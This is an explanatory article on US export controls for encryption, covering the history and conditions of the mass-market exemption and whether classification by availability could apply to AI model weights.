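# Mass-market encryption exemptions and the classification of AI model weights by availability

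## Export controls, encryption and model weights: the basic terms

Export controls are government rules on which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave the country, where they may go and who may receive them. The United States has long applied such rules to encryption, the scrambling of data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Since the late 1990s it has relaxed them for encryption products that sell widely to the general public. As a result, two programs can use the same encryption algorithm with keys of the same length, yet one exporter needs a license, or a standing exception to the license requirement, for most foreign destinations, while the other needs neither. The difference can lie entirely in how the programs are sold. *Mass market (Section 740.17)*, a guidance page from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes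 and administers these controls, states that some items change class "based on the way they are sold".

US officials have recently faced a similar choice about AI models. A January 2025 rule would have required licenses to export the most powerful models, but it exempted models whose files the public could already download. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told the developer Anthropic that it needed a license before foreigners could use two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, even over the internet. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) describes that order as the first US export control applied to an AI model rather than to the chips that train it. Neither measure is still in force. It remains an open question whether the way a model reaches its users is a sound reason to control it or leave it alone.

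### Licenses, lists and exceptions

The International Trade Administration's *U.S. Export Controls* defines an export license as a government document that authorizes a specific export transaction. Only 5 percent of exports need one, according to the federal guide *How to get an export license or permit*. BIS handled about 30,500 license applications in 2025 and took 62 days on average, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. A wait that long is close to a ban for software that customers expect to download in a minute, though a seller of machine tools can plan around it.

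The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover commercial items that may also have military, terrorist or weapons-proliferation uses, along with certain military items. The State Department runs a separate regime for arms. An exporter first determines whether an item is "subject to the EAR." If it isn't, the exporter has no obligations to BIS. If it is, the exporter then finds its Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), a five-character code that places the item on the Commerce Control List.

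BIS's *Classify your item* explains how to read the code from left to right. In 5D002, the main entry for encryption software, 5 stands for telecommunications and information security, D for software, and 002 for the entry itself. The matching entry for equipment is 5A002. An item that comes under the EAR but fits no entry is labeled EAR99 and seldom needs a license. BIS also tells exporters to ask where the item is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it, because the need for a license doesn't depend on the code alone.

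BIS's *License exceptions* defines a license exception as an authorization to export, under stated conditions, an item that would otherwise require a license. Encryption has its own exception, called License Exception ENC. According to BIS, exporters can send most encryption products to most destinations under ENC once they have done the required classification and reporting, and no level of encryption is "unexportable".

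This makes the difference between the two programs in the opening example smaller than it first appears. The exporter of the more tightly controlled program usually won't have to apply for a license today, and BIS requires largely the same paperwork for both. But permission under ENC depends on the product, the customer, the use and the destination, and some shipments still need a license. The mass-market program doesn't require a license for most destinations, so its exporter doesn't need an exception for them.

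The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of exporting states that maintain a common list of items with both civil and military uses, which the United States copies into its own control list. Entries 5A002 and 5D002 come from Wassenaar, and changing them requires the members' agreement. The United States added the entries for mass-market products, 5A992.c and 5D992.c, and can change them on its own. A product that qualifies as mass-market therefore moves from a shared entry to a national one, where only anti-terrorism controls apply.

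### Key length

An encryption key is a string of bits, each a 0 or a 1, that determines how an algorithm scrambles a message. In symmetric encryption the same key scrambles the message and unscrambles it. Someone who intercepts the message and knows the algorithm, but lacks the key, can always try every possible key in turn. Key length fixes how long that search takes. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each added bit doubles the work:

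- 40 bits: 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion keys
- 56 bits: 2⁵⁶, or about 72,000 trillion keys
- ratio: 2⁵⁶ ÷ 2⁴⁰ = 2¹⁶ = 65,536

A computer that could try every 40-bit key in one hour would need 65,536 hours, about seven and a half years, to try every 56-bit key.

The present control entry still includes such a number. It covers items that use cryptography to keep data confidential with a symmetric key of more than 56 bits, or the equivalent, if they meet further conditions. This is classification by capability, which means deciding whether to control an item by what it can do, measured directly or through a proxy. Key length is a good proxy because anyone can check it and, for a sound algorithm, it determines exactly how many possible keys an attacker would have to search. But ordinary products now use keys of 128 bits or more, so nearly all of them exceed the 56-bit threshold, and it does little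 to distinguish between them.

The mass-market rule is an example of classification by availability, in which the decision to control an item depends on how widely people can already get it or its equivalent. Unlike key length, which is the same whoever buys the product, availability depends on the market, and a seller can change it without changing the code.

### Three routes out of control

The mass-market route exists only for encryption products. To qualify, a product must meet the Cryptography Note (Note 3 to Category 5, Part 2 of the control list), whose central condition is that the general public can buy the product at retail. A product that meets the note is still subject to the EAR, and its maker generally still has duties to BIS. For many products, the maker must file an annual report classifying its own goods. For chips, software development kits and similar components, the maker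 must submit a formal request, which BIS must answer before the lighter mass-market status applies. Some products, including digital forensics tools, cannot have that status however they are sold.

Publication has a wider scope and a stronger effect. The eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, part of the government's continuously updated online edition of federal regulations, treats unclassified software or technology as "published" once someone has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". This can happen through a public library, a conference that anyone interested can attend, or a website that anyone can visit. Published material is generally not subject to the EAR, so the exporter does not need to find an ECCN or seek a license. Audience size does not determine whether something is published. A file on an open website can qualify even if only three people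 have read it, and a program with a hundred million paying users probably does not qualify if none of them may copy it for others.

The general rule has exceptions, including encryption and computer files that a machine can use directly to make a gun. Encryption source code, the human-readable instructions that a programmer writes, stops being subject to the EAR only after the publisher emails the government a notice, according to BIS's *Encryption items not subject to the EAR*. Object code, the compiled version that a computer runs, can also be exempt if its source code is public and the notice covers it. A new product does not count as publicly available merely because it contains open-source encryption code; its maker has to assess the product as a whole.

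A free app can use both routes in turn. Its maker first classifies it as a mass-market product and files the paperwork once. If the app is then free for anyone to download, it is no longer subject to the EAR. BIS explained in *Publicly Available Mass Market Encryption Software* (2011) that nothing in the rules stopped a company from making such software public, and that any user anywhere could then download it, so removing it from the regulations would have no effect on export control policy.

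Foreign availability depends on what suppliers in other countries offer, regardless of what the American seller does. Under eCFR's *§ 768.1 Introduction*, the Secretary of Commerce can find that an item is in fact obtainable from a non-US source, in comparable quality and in a quantity large enough to make the US control ineffective. The definition of comparable quality covers function, technological approach, performance thresholds, and maintainability and service life. The finding can lead to decontrol, the removal of the license requirement. The President may keep the control on national security grounds, but must then negotiate with the governments of the supplying countries to end the foreign availability.

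Encryption companies could not use this procedure to force a finding in their favor, because the section exempts from mandatory review the encryption items that the government moved in 1996 from the munitions list (the State Department's list of arms) to the Commerce list. The existence of strong foreign encryption could still be an argument for changing the rules, but it did not legally entitle a company to a review.

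The routes differ in who has to act. A publisher can usually complete the publication route alone, without an official decision. Mass-market treatment depends on the seller's commercial practice and on criteria that BIS interprets. Foreign availability requires suppliers abroad, evidence about their products and a formal decision by the US government. The difference matters a good deal for AI because a developer can put a model on the internet in an afternoon.

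### Model weights

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. As Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, the weights and the model's architecture (the design that determines how those numbers combine) together make up the entire functioning model. Weights are stored as files, and anyone with the files and enough computing hardware can run the model, copy it or give it away.

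The leading US developers have mostly kept their weights private. They run the models on their own servers and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send prompts and receive replies. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle 2026) contrasts these closed-weight models with open-weight models, whose weights are public and which users can run themselves. Using a closed-weight model through an app or an API is called hosted access, and the weights stay on the provider's machines.

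Anyone who has the weights can also alter the model. Fine-tuning is further training that changes a finished model's behavior at a small fraction of the original cost. A business might use it to adapt a general model to legal documents or medical notes, while someone else might use it to make the model stop refusing dangerous requests. Some providers offer fine-tuning as a service on their closed models, where they can monitor what customers do and stop them. They cannot do this with open weights because, as Khawam (2026) stresses in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, developers lose control of weights once they have published them.

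Under current US law, weights that anyone may download and redistribute qualify as "published" under section 734.7. Weights whose license limits redistribution are a harder case. The 2025 rule created an ECCN for model weights, 4E091, but *The Open Weight Paradox* notes that the entry did not cover weights that were "published" under the same definition. The rule also excluded closed models below a threshold of training computation, according to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, a November 2026 rule, confirms that the government never enforced the 2025 rule and formally rescinds it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists 4E091 among the provisions removed.

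Closed weights thus have no entry of their own on the control list. Under BIS's general principle for unlisted items, they would be EAR99 unless another entry describes them or the agency singles out a company by letter, as it did in June 2026. The mass-market route belongs to the list's encryption category and has no equivalent for AI models, though a future rule on weights might borrow from it.

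### Sorting models by availability

The government has already come close to sorting models by how developers distribute them. A planned federal review of new models would cover only closed ones, according to AFP's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026), which cites Axios. If so, a developer could avoid the review by releasing its model openly. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* objects that ordinary use of open models also carries significant and foreseeable risks. It opposes banning open models but argues that openness alone should not excuse a developer from reducing those risks.

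The best reason for a rule based on availability is the one BIS gave in 2011, that controlling what everybody can already get burdens the exporter without keeping anything from anyone. Whether that reasoning applies to models depends partly on what "available" means for them. The public can download open weights but can also change them, and the encryption rule had conditions about modification. Hosted models look more like retail goods, with posted prices and enormous numbers of customers, but those customers don't receive a copy of the model. When the June order arrived, Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, which no seller of boxed encryption software could have done with its product. AFP's *US govt lifts restrictions on powerful AI models, Anthropic says* (2026) reported that the government had lifted the restrictions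 by July 1.

If publication ends export control, the first developer to publish a dangerous model ends the control on it, regardless of how the government views the risk. Anyone drafting an availability rule for model weights would therefore have to decide whether a developer's own release counts, or only the prior existence of an equivalent model from someone else. The second option would also require a way to tell whether two models are equivalent. Key length gave a rough way to compare encryption products, but there is no measure that simple for model weights.

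## How US encryption rules moved from key length to retail sale

In 1992, an American company that wanted to sell encryption software abroad needed, above all, to keep the key short. By 2002, it could export retail products with keys of any length to most countries. In between, the government also considered who the buyer was and which country the product was going to. Each new rule kept some of the earlier tests, so key length stayed in the regulations, but it gradually came to determine mostly how much paperwork the exporter had to do rather than whether the product could be exported.

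### The 40-bit arrangement of 1992

Until the end of 1996, most encryption products were on the munitions list, and exporting them required the State Department's permission. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government, strongly influenced what the department allowed. According to Reason's *Code Words* (1992), the agency had used 40-year-old regulations to keep American companies from exporting almost anything that used cryptography. The Software Publishers Association, an industry group, estimated that annual sales of encryption software could exceed $5 billion within five years.

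On July 17, 1992, the association and the Bush administration agreed to relax some export limits on mass-market software. The State Department would allow the export of a mass-market program that used RC2 or RC4, two algorithms owned by RSA Data Security, with a key of up to 40 bits, according to Garfinkel's *NSA allows encryption*. The department would still refuse mass-market software that used the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the government's own algorithm, which has a 56-bit key. Retail sale made a program eligible for the arrangement, but approval also depended on its algorithm and key length.

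Forty-bit keys were weak even then. Garfinkel reported that a computer running 100 million instructions per second could break a message encrypted with one in a year, and a software director at the computer maker NeXT said that a few hundred of its workstations could do it in a day. Eugene Spafford, a computer security expert at Purdue University, inferred that the NSA either wanted encryption to be difficult and expensive to use or already knew how to break these algorithms. If the NSA did know, the limit made sense because the government would be releasing only encryption it could still read.

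### The transfer to Commerce in 1996

President Clinton's Executive Order 13026 and an accompanying memorandum, both dated November 15, 1996, moved encryption to the Commerce Control List, except for items designed or adapted specifically for military use. The U.S. Department of State's *Amendment to the International Traffic In Arms Regulations* (1996) removed these items from the munitions list on December 30, and a Commerce rule in the Federal Register (1996) brought them under Commerce's controls the same day. Exporters now dealt with the Bureau of Export Administration, renamed BIS in 2002. They still needed a license for every destination except Canada unless the bureau released a product from the new encryption controls. The bureau told exporters to allow 40 days for each application.

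The General Software Note already exempted ordinary software from most licensing if the public could buy it at retail. Encryption software qualified for that exemption only after a one-time government review. The review criteria, also in the Federal Register (1996), contained an early version of the retail test. A program qualified for a decision within 15 working days if the public could buy it from stock over the counter, by mail order or by telephone, and users could install it without substantial help from the supplier. A telephone help line did not count as substantial help.

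To get an answer within seven working days, the program also had to use RC2 or RC4 with a key of no more than 40 bits and prevent users and other programs from altering the encryption. The applicant telephoned Commerce for a sample text and key, ran them through the program and sent in the result so that officials could confirm that the program implemented the approved algorithm correctly. The 15-day track set no maximum key length, but it offered only a quick decision. If the bureau declined to release the program, its maker still had to apply for licenses.

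In return for allowing exports of 56-bit products, the government wanted companies to build "key recovery" into their products, a feature that would let officials with legal authority obtain the readable text without the user's cooperation or knowledge. During 1997 and 1998, a company could export 56-bit products without that feature if it submitted a plan for developing or marketing key-recovery products and showed progress every six months. Products that already had key recovery received favorable consideration, and the criteria set no maximum key length for them. Key length still mattered as a proxy for the government's ability to read messages, so a product that guaranteed that ability by other means did not need a short key. The agents who held the keys had to hand them over within two hours of an authorized request.

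### Buyers and borders in December 1998

The government dropped the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products two years later. The rule published on December 31 in the Federal Register (1998) let companies export these products, after a technical review, to every country except Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria. The rule covered DES, which the State Department had refused to release in mass-market software in 1992. It also extended the mass-market review from software to hardware, and let companies with approved 40-bit programs raise them to 56 bits by notifying the bureau.

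Above 56 bits, export eligibility depended on the buyer. The rule created License Exception ENC, which let companies export encryption of any key length to the foreign subsidiaries of US firms in all but the seven excluded countries. Banks, insurers, health organizations and online merchants could also receive strong encryption in about 45 listed countries and territories, with different limits for each group. A hospital in Germany could receive a product that a German drug manufacturer could not, because the health category excluded pharmaceutical companies. Online merchants could use the encryption to take orders and payments, but not for general messaging.

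These conditions made sense if the government was worried about private communication between people it might want to monitor. Hospitals and banks could protect their own transactions, but the rule repeatedly barred "customer to customer" communications. Exporters also had to know what business each buyer was in and, for some products, limit what buyers could do with them. A company selling the same product to millions of strangers could hardly meet such conditions.

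In the same month, the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement changed their common list at a meeting on December 2 and 3 (Wassenaar Arrangement, *Public Statement*, 1998). Until then, the list had covered cryptography of any key length unless a specific exemption or the General Software Note applied (Global Affairs Canada, *Notice to Exporters*). Members that applied the note to encryption therefore did not control mass-market programs, however strong they were. The activist Greg Taylor reported in *preliminary Wassenaar details from three countries* (1998) that an Australian defense official had told him the country's signals intelligence agency had always considered this an oversight.

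The members removed encryption from the General Software Note and wrote a separate Cryptography Note for it. Mass-market products were now exempt from control only if their symmetric keys were 64 bits or shorter, and the limit for other products was 56 bits. A 64-bit key has 256 times as many possible values as a 56-bit key and about 16.8 million times as many as a 40-bit key, so American exporters stood to gain. Exporters elsewhere could lose, because a 128-bit program that had been exempt under the old note became subject to control.

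This explains why reports of the same meeting contradict one another. The US Commerce Department's press release *U.S. Applauds Agreement on Encryption in International Export Control Regime* (1998) welcomed a modernization of the controls, and a German government statement was titled *Export control for encryption technology loosened*. But Reuters' *U.S. claims victory on global encryption exports* (1998) reported that US officials had persuaded other countries to control mass-market software for the first time. In *1998 Statements on Cryptography* (1998), the Internet Architecture Board (IAB) and its sister body the IESG, which oversee internet standards, deplored the change because it would limit the availability of encryption software. The critics were right that controls on mass-market software became tighter outside the United States. Taylor also heard that the 64-bit restriction would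 last for two years before a review, and the members later abandoned it.

### The "retail" rule of January 14, 2000

The United States adopted the 64-bit limit only in January 2000, after it had decided to relax its export rules much further. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) carried out a policy the White House had announced in September 1999. Companies could export encryption of any key length to any non-government buyer outside the seven excluded countries, usually after a technical review. This replaced the separate permissions for banks, hospitals and merchants. Companies could also sell a product to foreign governments if the bureau classified it as "retail".

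To count as retail, a product first had to be generally available to the public through at least one of these channels:

- sale in tangible form through retail outlets independent of the manufacturer;
- sale or transfer, in tangible or intangible form, of a product designed specifically for individual consumers;
- sale in large volume, without restriction, by mail order, electronic transaction or telephone.

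It also had to meet all of these conditions:

- the user cannot easily change the cryptographic functionality;
- the product does not need substantial support for installation and use;
- nobody has modified or customized the cryptographic functionality to a customer's specification;
- the product is not network infrastructure, such as a high-end router or switch designed for large volumes of communications.

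The definition sets no key length and no minimum number of sales for a "large volume", so the bureau had room for judgment. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Announces Streamlined Encryption Export Regulations* (2000) explained that officials would consider a product's functionality, sales volume and distribution methods. A service contract or other significant vendor help beyond what the product needed to operate counted as substantial support, but calls to a help desk did not.

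Some of the conditions describe a product that its maker cannot easily adapt for a particular government or army. A standard program sold in shops gives every buyer the same encryption. A product that the supplier tailors, installs and maintains for one customer may meet that customer's military or intelligence needs much better, even if it uses the same algorithm. The exclusion of high-end routers serves a different purpose. Such a router can encrypt a whole organization's traffic, so it protects more communication than a home router does, though each message is no harder to break. The test therefore still considered a product's capability, but judged it by scale of use instead of key strength.

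The bureau's list of products that could qualify under these conditions included general-purpose operating systems, low-end servers, routers and firewalls for homes and small offices, and encryption products that people could download free or anonymously. Another clause extended retail treatment to any encryption product or network-based application functionally equivalent to one the bureau had already classified as retail. A company could therefore obtain retail status because of another company's product, even if its own sales were small. The clause broadened classification by availability beyond a product's own sales channels to include whether buyers could already get the same functionality elsewhere.

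#### Governments and other buyers

The distinction between retail and other products mattered mainly for sales to governments. A company could export a consumer operating system with 128-bit encryption to a foreign ministry once the bureau had classified it as retail. It could export a high-end router with the same algorithm and key length to a foreign bank after review, but needed a license to export it to the ministry. The bureau said it might look favorably on license applications for civil uses such as tax collection and social insurance.

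The definition of a government buyer covered national, regional and local departments, government research institutions, international governmental organizations, and state companies that made or distributed items on the Wassenaar munitions list, but left out utilities, banks, schools, civil health organizations and transport companies. Telephone companies and internet service providers could obtain any product without a license for their own use or to serve the general public. They needed a license only when they used a non-retail product for a service specific to a government, such as a private network for one of its agencies.

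The rules let governments have retail encryption products, even though governments were presumably the buyers whose communications US intelligence most wanted to read. This was probably because an official could buy a retail program in a shop or download it, and the seller would have no reliable way to know that the buyer worked for a government. In the U.S. Department of Commerce announcement, Commerce Secretary William Daley described the policy as adjusting the regulations to "marketplace realities". The United States kept its license requirement for sales that were more likely to involve a known customer, a contract and a delivery address.

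The rules for downloads also distinguished between retail and non-retail products. A company that offered a non-retail product online had to check whether the requesting computer had a government or military address, such as one ending in ".gov" or ".mil". The person downloading the product also had to confirm that it was not for a government. Retail products were exempt from this screening.

#### Review and reporting

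Before most exports, a company sent the bureau a description of the product's algorithms and key lengths and explained how it had prevented users from modifying the encryption. For compiled programs, it also described its protection against decompilation, the recovery of readable code. A copy went to an encryption coordinator at Fort Meade, Maryland, the NSA's headquarters. Thirty days after the bureau received a complete request, the company could start selling to non-government buyers unless the bureau told it otherwise. It could sell to governments only after the bureau classified the product as retail.

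The bureau insisted that the review was for classifying products, not for delaying or denying sales, and companies could appeal a classification. But the government still learned how each product worked before it spread. After the review, a company could lengthen the product's keys without another one if a corporate official certified in writing that nothing else in the encryption had changed. It still needed a classification if it wanted retail status. Eight years earlier, lengthening a mass-market program's keys from 40 to 56 bits had been enough to block its export.

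Exporters also had to report certain sales twice a year. For direct sales, they reported the recipient's name and address and the quantity. For sales through a distributor, they named the distributor and, if they normally collected the information, the final customer. They did not have to report retail products sold to individual consumers, free or anonymous downloads, or products with keys of 64 bits or less. These exemptions suited the retail category, since a company that sells through shops seldom knows who its customers are.

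The January 2000 rule contained two categories that are easy to confuse. "Mass-market" products met the Cryptography Note, had keys of up to 64 bits, and moved to ECCNs 5A992 and 5D992. "Retail" products could have longer keys but stayed under 5A002 and 5D002, and companies exported them under License Exception ENC. Both categories required general availability to the public and encryption that users could not easily change. The rule treated them differently because Wassenaar still had a 64-bit limit, and the United States used its own license exception to ease exports of products with longer keys.

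### Public source code and the courts

The rules for source code developed separately. When Commerce took over encryption controls in 1996, it kept encryption software under the EAR even if the software was publicly available. Commerce justified this in the Federal Register by citing the software's "functional capacity" to encrypt, rather than any information it might convey. The regulations covered encryption source code on a diskette but not the same code printed in a book.

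People who wanted to publish code challenged this distinction as a restriction on speech. The State Department had allowed the engineer Philip Karn to export a cryptography textbook but not a disk of its source code, and in 1996 a federal district court sided with the government in *Karn v. Department of State*. In May 1999, a Ninth Circuit appeals panel ruled the other way in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, holding that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint on the mathematician Daniel Bernstein's publication of source code. The court withdrew that opinion a few months later to rehear the case with more judges. In April 2000, the Sixth Circuit held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code, and sent the law professor Peter Junger's case back to the lower court to consider the new regulations. The Supreme Court never ruled on the question,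 and the January 2000 rule removed much of the practical reason to litigate it.

Under that rule, anyone could export publicly available encryption source code without a review if they sent the Bureau of Export Administration a copy of the code or its internet address by the time of export. Code whose publisher charged a licensing fee or royalty for commercial products made with it went under License Exception ENC instead, but also needed only a notice. The bureau attributed the change partly to the "open source" approach to software development. Publishers did not have to find out who was downloading the code. They still could not knowingly send it to the seven excluded countries, but posting it on an open website did not count as doing so.

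Public source code did not have to meet the retail conditions. Anyone could publish code that any programmer could change, while a company selling a finished program had to show that users could not easily change its encryption. The modification condition makes more sense if it was meant to ensure that customers used the same product the government had reviewed. A goal of keeping adaptable encryption from foreign users would be hard to reconcile with the exemption for public source code.

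Later rules simplified this exemption. From October 2000, compiled programs made from such code could be exported on the same terms if they were free, and the 2002 rule ended the separate treatment of code that carried a commercial fee. BIS still required notification. Throughout, the exemption depended on whether the code was public, and keys of any length were allowed.

### Friendly countries and longer keys

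The European Union was relaxing its own rules in 2000, and American companies asked for equal treatment. The Federal Register (2000) published the US response on October 19. Companies could now send all encryption products except equipment and software for breaking encryption to the 15 EU members and eight other countries, including Japan, Australia and Switzerland, as soon as they had filed a classification request. They no longer had to wait 30 days or distinguish between government and private buyers. Because the rule depended on the destination, a company could send a high-end router to the French government as easily as a consumer program.

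The January retail definition covered products "sold in large volume", which a company could not show for a new product before its release. The October rule also added products that "will be sold" in large volume, so a company could rely on expected sales. This made the test workable for software releases, but the bureau sometimes had to classify a product by a forecast of its availability.

Makers of devices whose only controlled feature was short-range wireless encryption, such as Bluetooth, also no longer needed a review; the examples included cameras, refrigerators and washing machines. Makers of mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits could classify them on their own after sending technical information to the bureau, without waiting for a reply. According to the Federal Register notice, companies had complained that the January rule was complex and the reporting burdensome. The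 bureau dropped the reporting requirement for common desktop programs, among other things.

Wassenaar's members then agreed to remove the key-length limit from the Cryptography Note. The United States followed on June 6, 2002, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions and Clarifications to Encryption Controls in the Export Administration Regulations* (2002) first let mass-market products with keys longer than 64 bits move to 5A992 or 5D992. Thirty days after submitting a product for review, its maker could sell it to private and government buyers in most countries without a license or post-export reports. Sales to the EU and the eight other countries could start at once.

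A mass-market product with a key longer than 64 bits still needed a review, while a company whose product had a key of 64 bits or less only had to notify BIS. Otherwise, a product's treatment now depended on how it was sold, rather than on key length as in 1992, although it still had to meet the note's other conditions.

BIS kept the retail category for some products that did not qualify as mass-market, but it had replaced key length with other measures of capability. For example, equipment for virtual private networks, which carry encrypted traffic between distant sites, could count as retail if it handled no more than 10 megabits per second or no more than 100 encrypted connections at once. Companies could export such equipment to governments after BIS authorized it, but they still needed a license to export larger network equipment to governments outside the favored countries.

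In June 2010 BIS replaced individual reviews of most products with self-classification and annual reports. Companies had to register with the agency first, and more sensitive items still needed a 30-day review. The rule also narrowed the encryption category by considering a product's primary function. Sellers of ordinary mass-market programs now classified them using their own judgment about each program's market and design, though the government could check.

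### Dates, tests and results

| Date | What decided the outcome | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 1992 | Key length and algorithm | Mass-market software with 40-bit RC2 or RC4 could go abroad; DES could not |
| December 1996 | Key length, or government access to the text | Seven-day review for 40-bit mass-market software; 56-bit exports in return for key-recovery plans |
| December 1998, US rule | Key length up to 56 bits; buyer and destination above that | 56-bit products to most countries; longer keys for US subsidiaries and selected sectors |
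| December 1998, Wassenaar | Key length | 64-bit limit for mass-market products, 56-bit threshold for others |
| January 2000 | Manner of sale and buyer | Retail products to governments and private buyers; other products to private buyers only, unless licensed |
| January 2000, source code | Publication | Public source code free to export after a notice, with no review |
| October 2000 | Destination | Nearly all products to any buyer in 23 countries, without a 30-day wait |
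| June 2002 | Manner of sale | Mass-market treatment for any key length, with a 30-day review above 64 bits |
| June 2010 | Manner of sale, as judged by the maker | Self-classification for most mass-market products |

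## How a product qualifies as mass-market encryption

A maker classifies its own product as mass-market by checking it against the Cryptography Note. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Control Lists*, members last amended the list containing the note in December 2025, and each may bring the changes into force at a different time.

BIS explains the note only briefly. In *Notice to exporters 2018/07* (2018), the UK's Export Control Joint Unit explains each condition of the EU version that Britain then applied. The notice has no legal force even in Britain, and BIS may interpret the note differently. But both agencies start from the same Wassenaar text, and the British examples help show how the conditions apply to actual products.

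### Products that never reach the note

An exporter first asks whether the product is publicly available, since publication can take it outside the EAR. If it isn't, the exporter next asks whether it uses encryption to keep data secret, according to BIS's *Cryptography for Data Confidentiality*. Software that uses cryptography only to check a user's identity, sign a document, detect tampering or prevent copying does not count.

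The algorithm must also exceed the 56-bit threshold for symmetric keys or, according to the control entry in the Federal Register (2021), 512 bits for algorithms such as RSA, whose security depends on how hard it is to factor large numbers. The entry exempts certain smart cards, banking equipment and devices whose only encryption protects a short-range wireless link. It also leaves out many products whose main purpose is not security, communication or computing.

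A messaging program with 256-bit keys qualifies for none of these exclusions, so it falls under 5D002, the controlled entry for encryption software, unless it meets the terms of the Cryptography Note.

### The four conditions

A finished product must meet all of these conditions:

- The public can buy it, without restriction, from stock at a retail selling point.
- Users cannot easily change its cryptographic functions.
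- Users can install it without substantial further support from the supplier.
- The maker will give the authorities, on request, the details they need to check the other conditions.

Most of the regulators' guidance concerns the first condition. The second concerns the product's design and generally rules out source code, because a buyer can edit it.

### What counts as available

The full phrase in the note is "sold, without restriction, from stock at retail selling points". The sales can be over the counter, by mail order, by electronic transaction or by telephone. One of these channels is enough, so a company that sells only through its website can qualify.

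"Without restriction" refers to who may buy. British regulators look for a seller who does not limit, vet or discriminate between purchasers. Standard license terms and copyright do not necessarily count as restrictions. Unlike a published item, a program can therefore be mass-market even if its license forbids all buyers from copying it for others.

"From stock" excludes products made to order. A laptop buyer who chooses among standard amounts of memory is still buying from stock, but one who asks for an arbitrary change is not. *Notice to exporters 2018/07* compares this distinction to the one between choosing a car's paint color and ordering a specially designed engine.

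A clarifying text attached to the note adds two requirements. The first is that a buyer must be able to learn the product's price and main functions before purchase without consulting the supplier. A simple price inquiry does not count as consultation, so a seller who quotes a standard price by telephone can meet this requirement, but one who sets the price only after a meeting about the customer's needs probably cannot. A high price does not disqualify a product, and the regulators suggest comparing the price with those of similar products.

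Second, the product must be of potential interest to a wide range of individuals and businesses. Under the British reading, a product of interest only to lawyers, health workers or telecoms engineers would generally fail. A general-purpose tablet marketed to health workers could still pass, because people in other industries could use it too.

#### Products for businesses

BIS states that products sold only to businesses can also qualify, although most mass-market products are consumer goods. This is slightly at odds with the British guidance, under which a product should be "intended for use by the general public". However, the clarifying text mentions businesses as well as individuals, which supports the BIS reading. A company has a good case for an accounting program that any firm can order online at a listed price, but a poor case for a program it offers only to selected banks, even if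 that program costs less.

To decide whether a product qualifies, BIS weighs the quantity sold, the price, the technical skill a user needs, the existing sales channels, the typical customer and any "exclusionary practices" of the supplier. It doesn't set a minimum quantity or a maximum price. Sales figures are evidence that the public can get the product, but a seller with low sales can point to other evidence, such as an open order page. The test can therefore be applied to a new product, though two officials could reasonably disagree about a specialized one.

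#### Free downloads

A free program can apparently qualify as mass-market, even though the note says "sold". BIS's *§ 740.17 Encryption commodities, software, and technology (ENC)* provides that mass-market software which would otherwise count as publicly available stays under the EAR until its maker has met the classification requirements, and that makes sense only if free programs can qualify. For an ordinary app, the maker's own classification may now be enough, because BIS no longer asks for a report on most finished products.

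### Installation and disclosure

The installation condition refers to installation by an ordinary member of the public, not by a large organization's IT department. A product is unlikely to pass if it requires specialist training to install, or unusual cooling or power supplies. It would normally fail if only the supplier's technician can install it, or if the instructions are written for specialists. The seller may still print instructions on the box, run a help line or offer optional installation through the shop.

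The condition that users can install the product without substantial support from the supplier overlaps with availability, since a supplier who sends engineers to each site knows who the customers are and usually negotiates with them. It therefore tends to limit mass-market treatment to sales in which the seller has little chance to screen the buyer anyway.

The disclosure condition requires the maker to have technical details ready, but not necessarily to submit them. Under § 740.17, BIS can ask for more information about an encryption item at any time. If the company does not answer within 14 days, or a longer period BIS allows, BIS may suspend or revoke the item's eligibility for License Exception ENC. Companies that file no reports must still keep records and produce them when BIS asks.

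This duty is light compared with the review that a mass-market product faced in 2002. The government no longer sees most products before they go on sale, so it can ask about a product only if it already knows the product exists.

### Parts of mass-market products

The maker of a phone's wireless chip may sell it only to a few phone manufacturers, by the million and on negotiated terms. The chip would then fail the retail condition by itself, but the note's second paragraph lets such a component rely on the availability of the finished product.

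According to BIS, the component must be the same one that the factory installs in an existing mass-market product, or an aftermarket replacement with the same form, fit and function. It must also meet these conditions:

- information security is not its primary function;
- it does not change the product's cryptographic functions or add new ones;
- its features are fixed, and the maker has not designed or modified them to a customer's specification.

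The note again requires the maker to supply details on request. British examples of parts likely to qualify include Wi-Fi chips for an existing tablet and general-purpose processors for an existing smartphone. A chip built to speed up encryption would not qualify, because security is its main function. The British regulators interpret "existing" flexibly and will consider a part for the next model in a qualifying family if the maker can supply enough detail about that model.

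The paragraph also covers "executable software", which here means only the compiled software from a hardware component that qualifies under the note. The term excludes a complete image of the software running on a finished device. Ordinary apps are not covered by this paragraph and have to meet the retail conditions themselves.

A finished product's mass-market status extends to its parts, but a product that contains a mass-market chip still needs its own classification, as does one built with open-source code. Resellers can rely on the classification that the producer has published, according to BIS's *Encryption FAQs* (2017).

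### What passing changes

A qualifying device moves from 5A002 to 5A992.c, and qualifying software moves from 5D002 to 5D992.c. This removes the national security controls and the encryption-specific controls. The anti-terrorism controls remain, so the exporter still needs a license for a few destinations. Sanctions and the general restrictions on certain buyers and uses can also block a sale.

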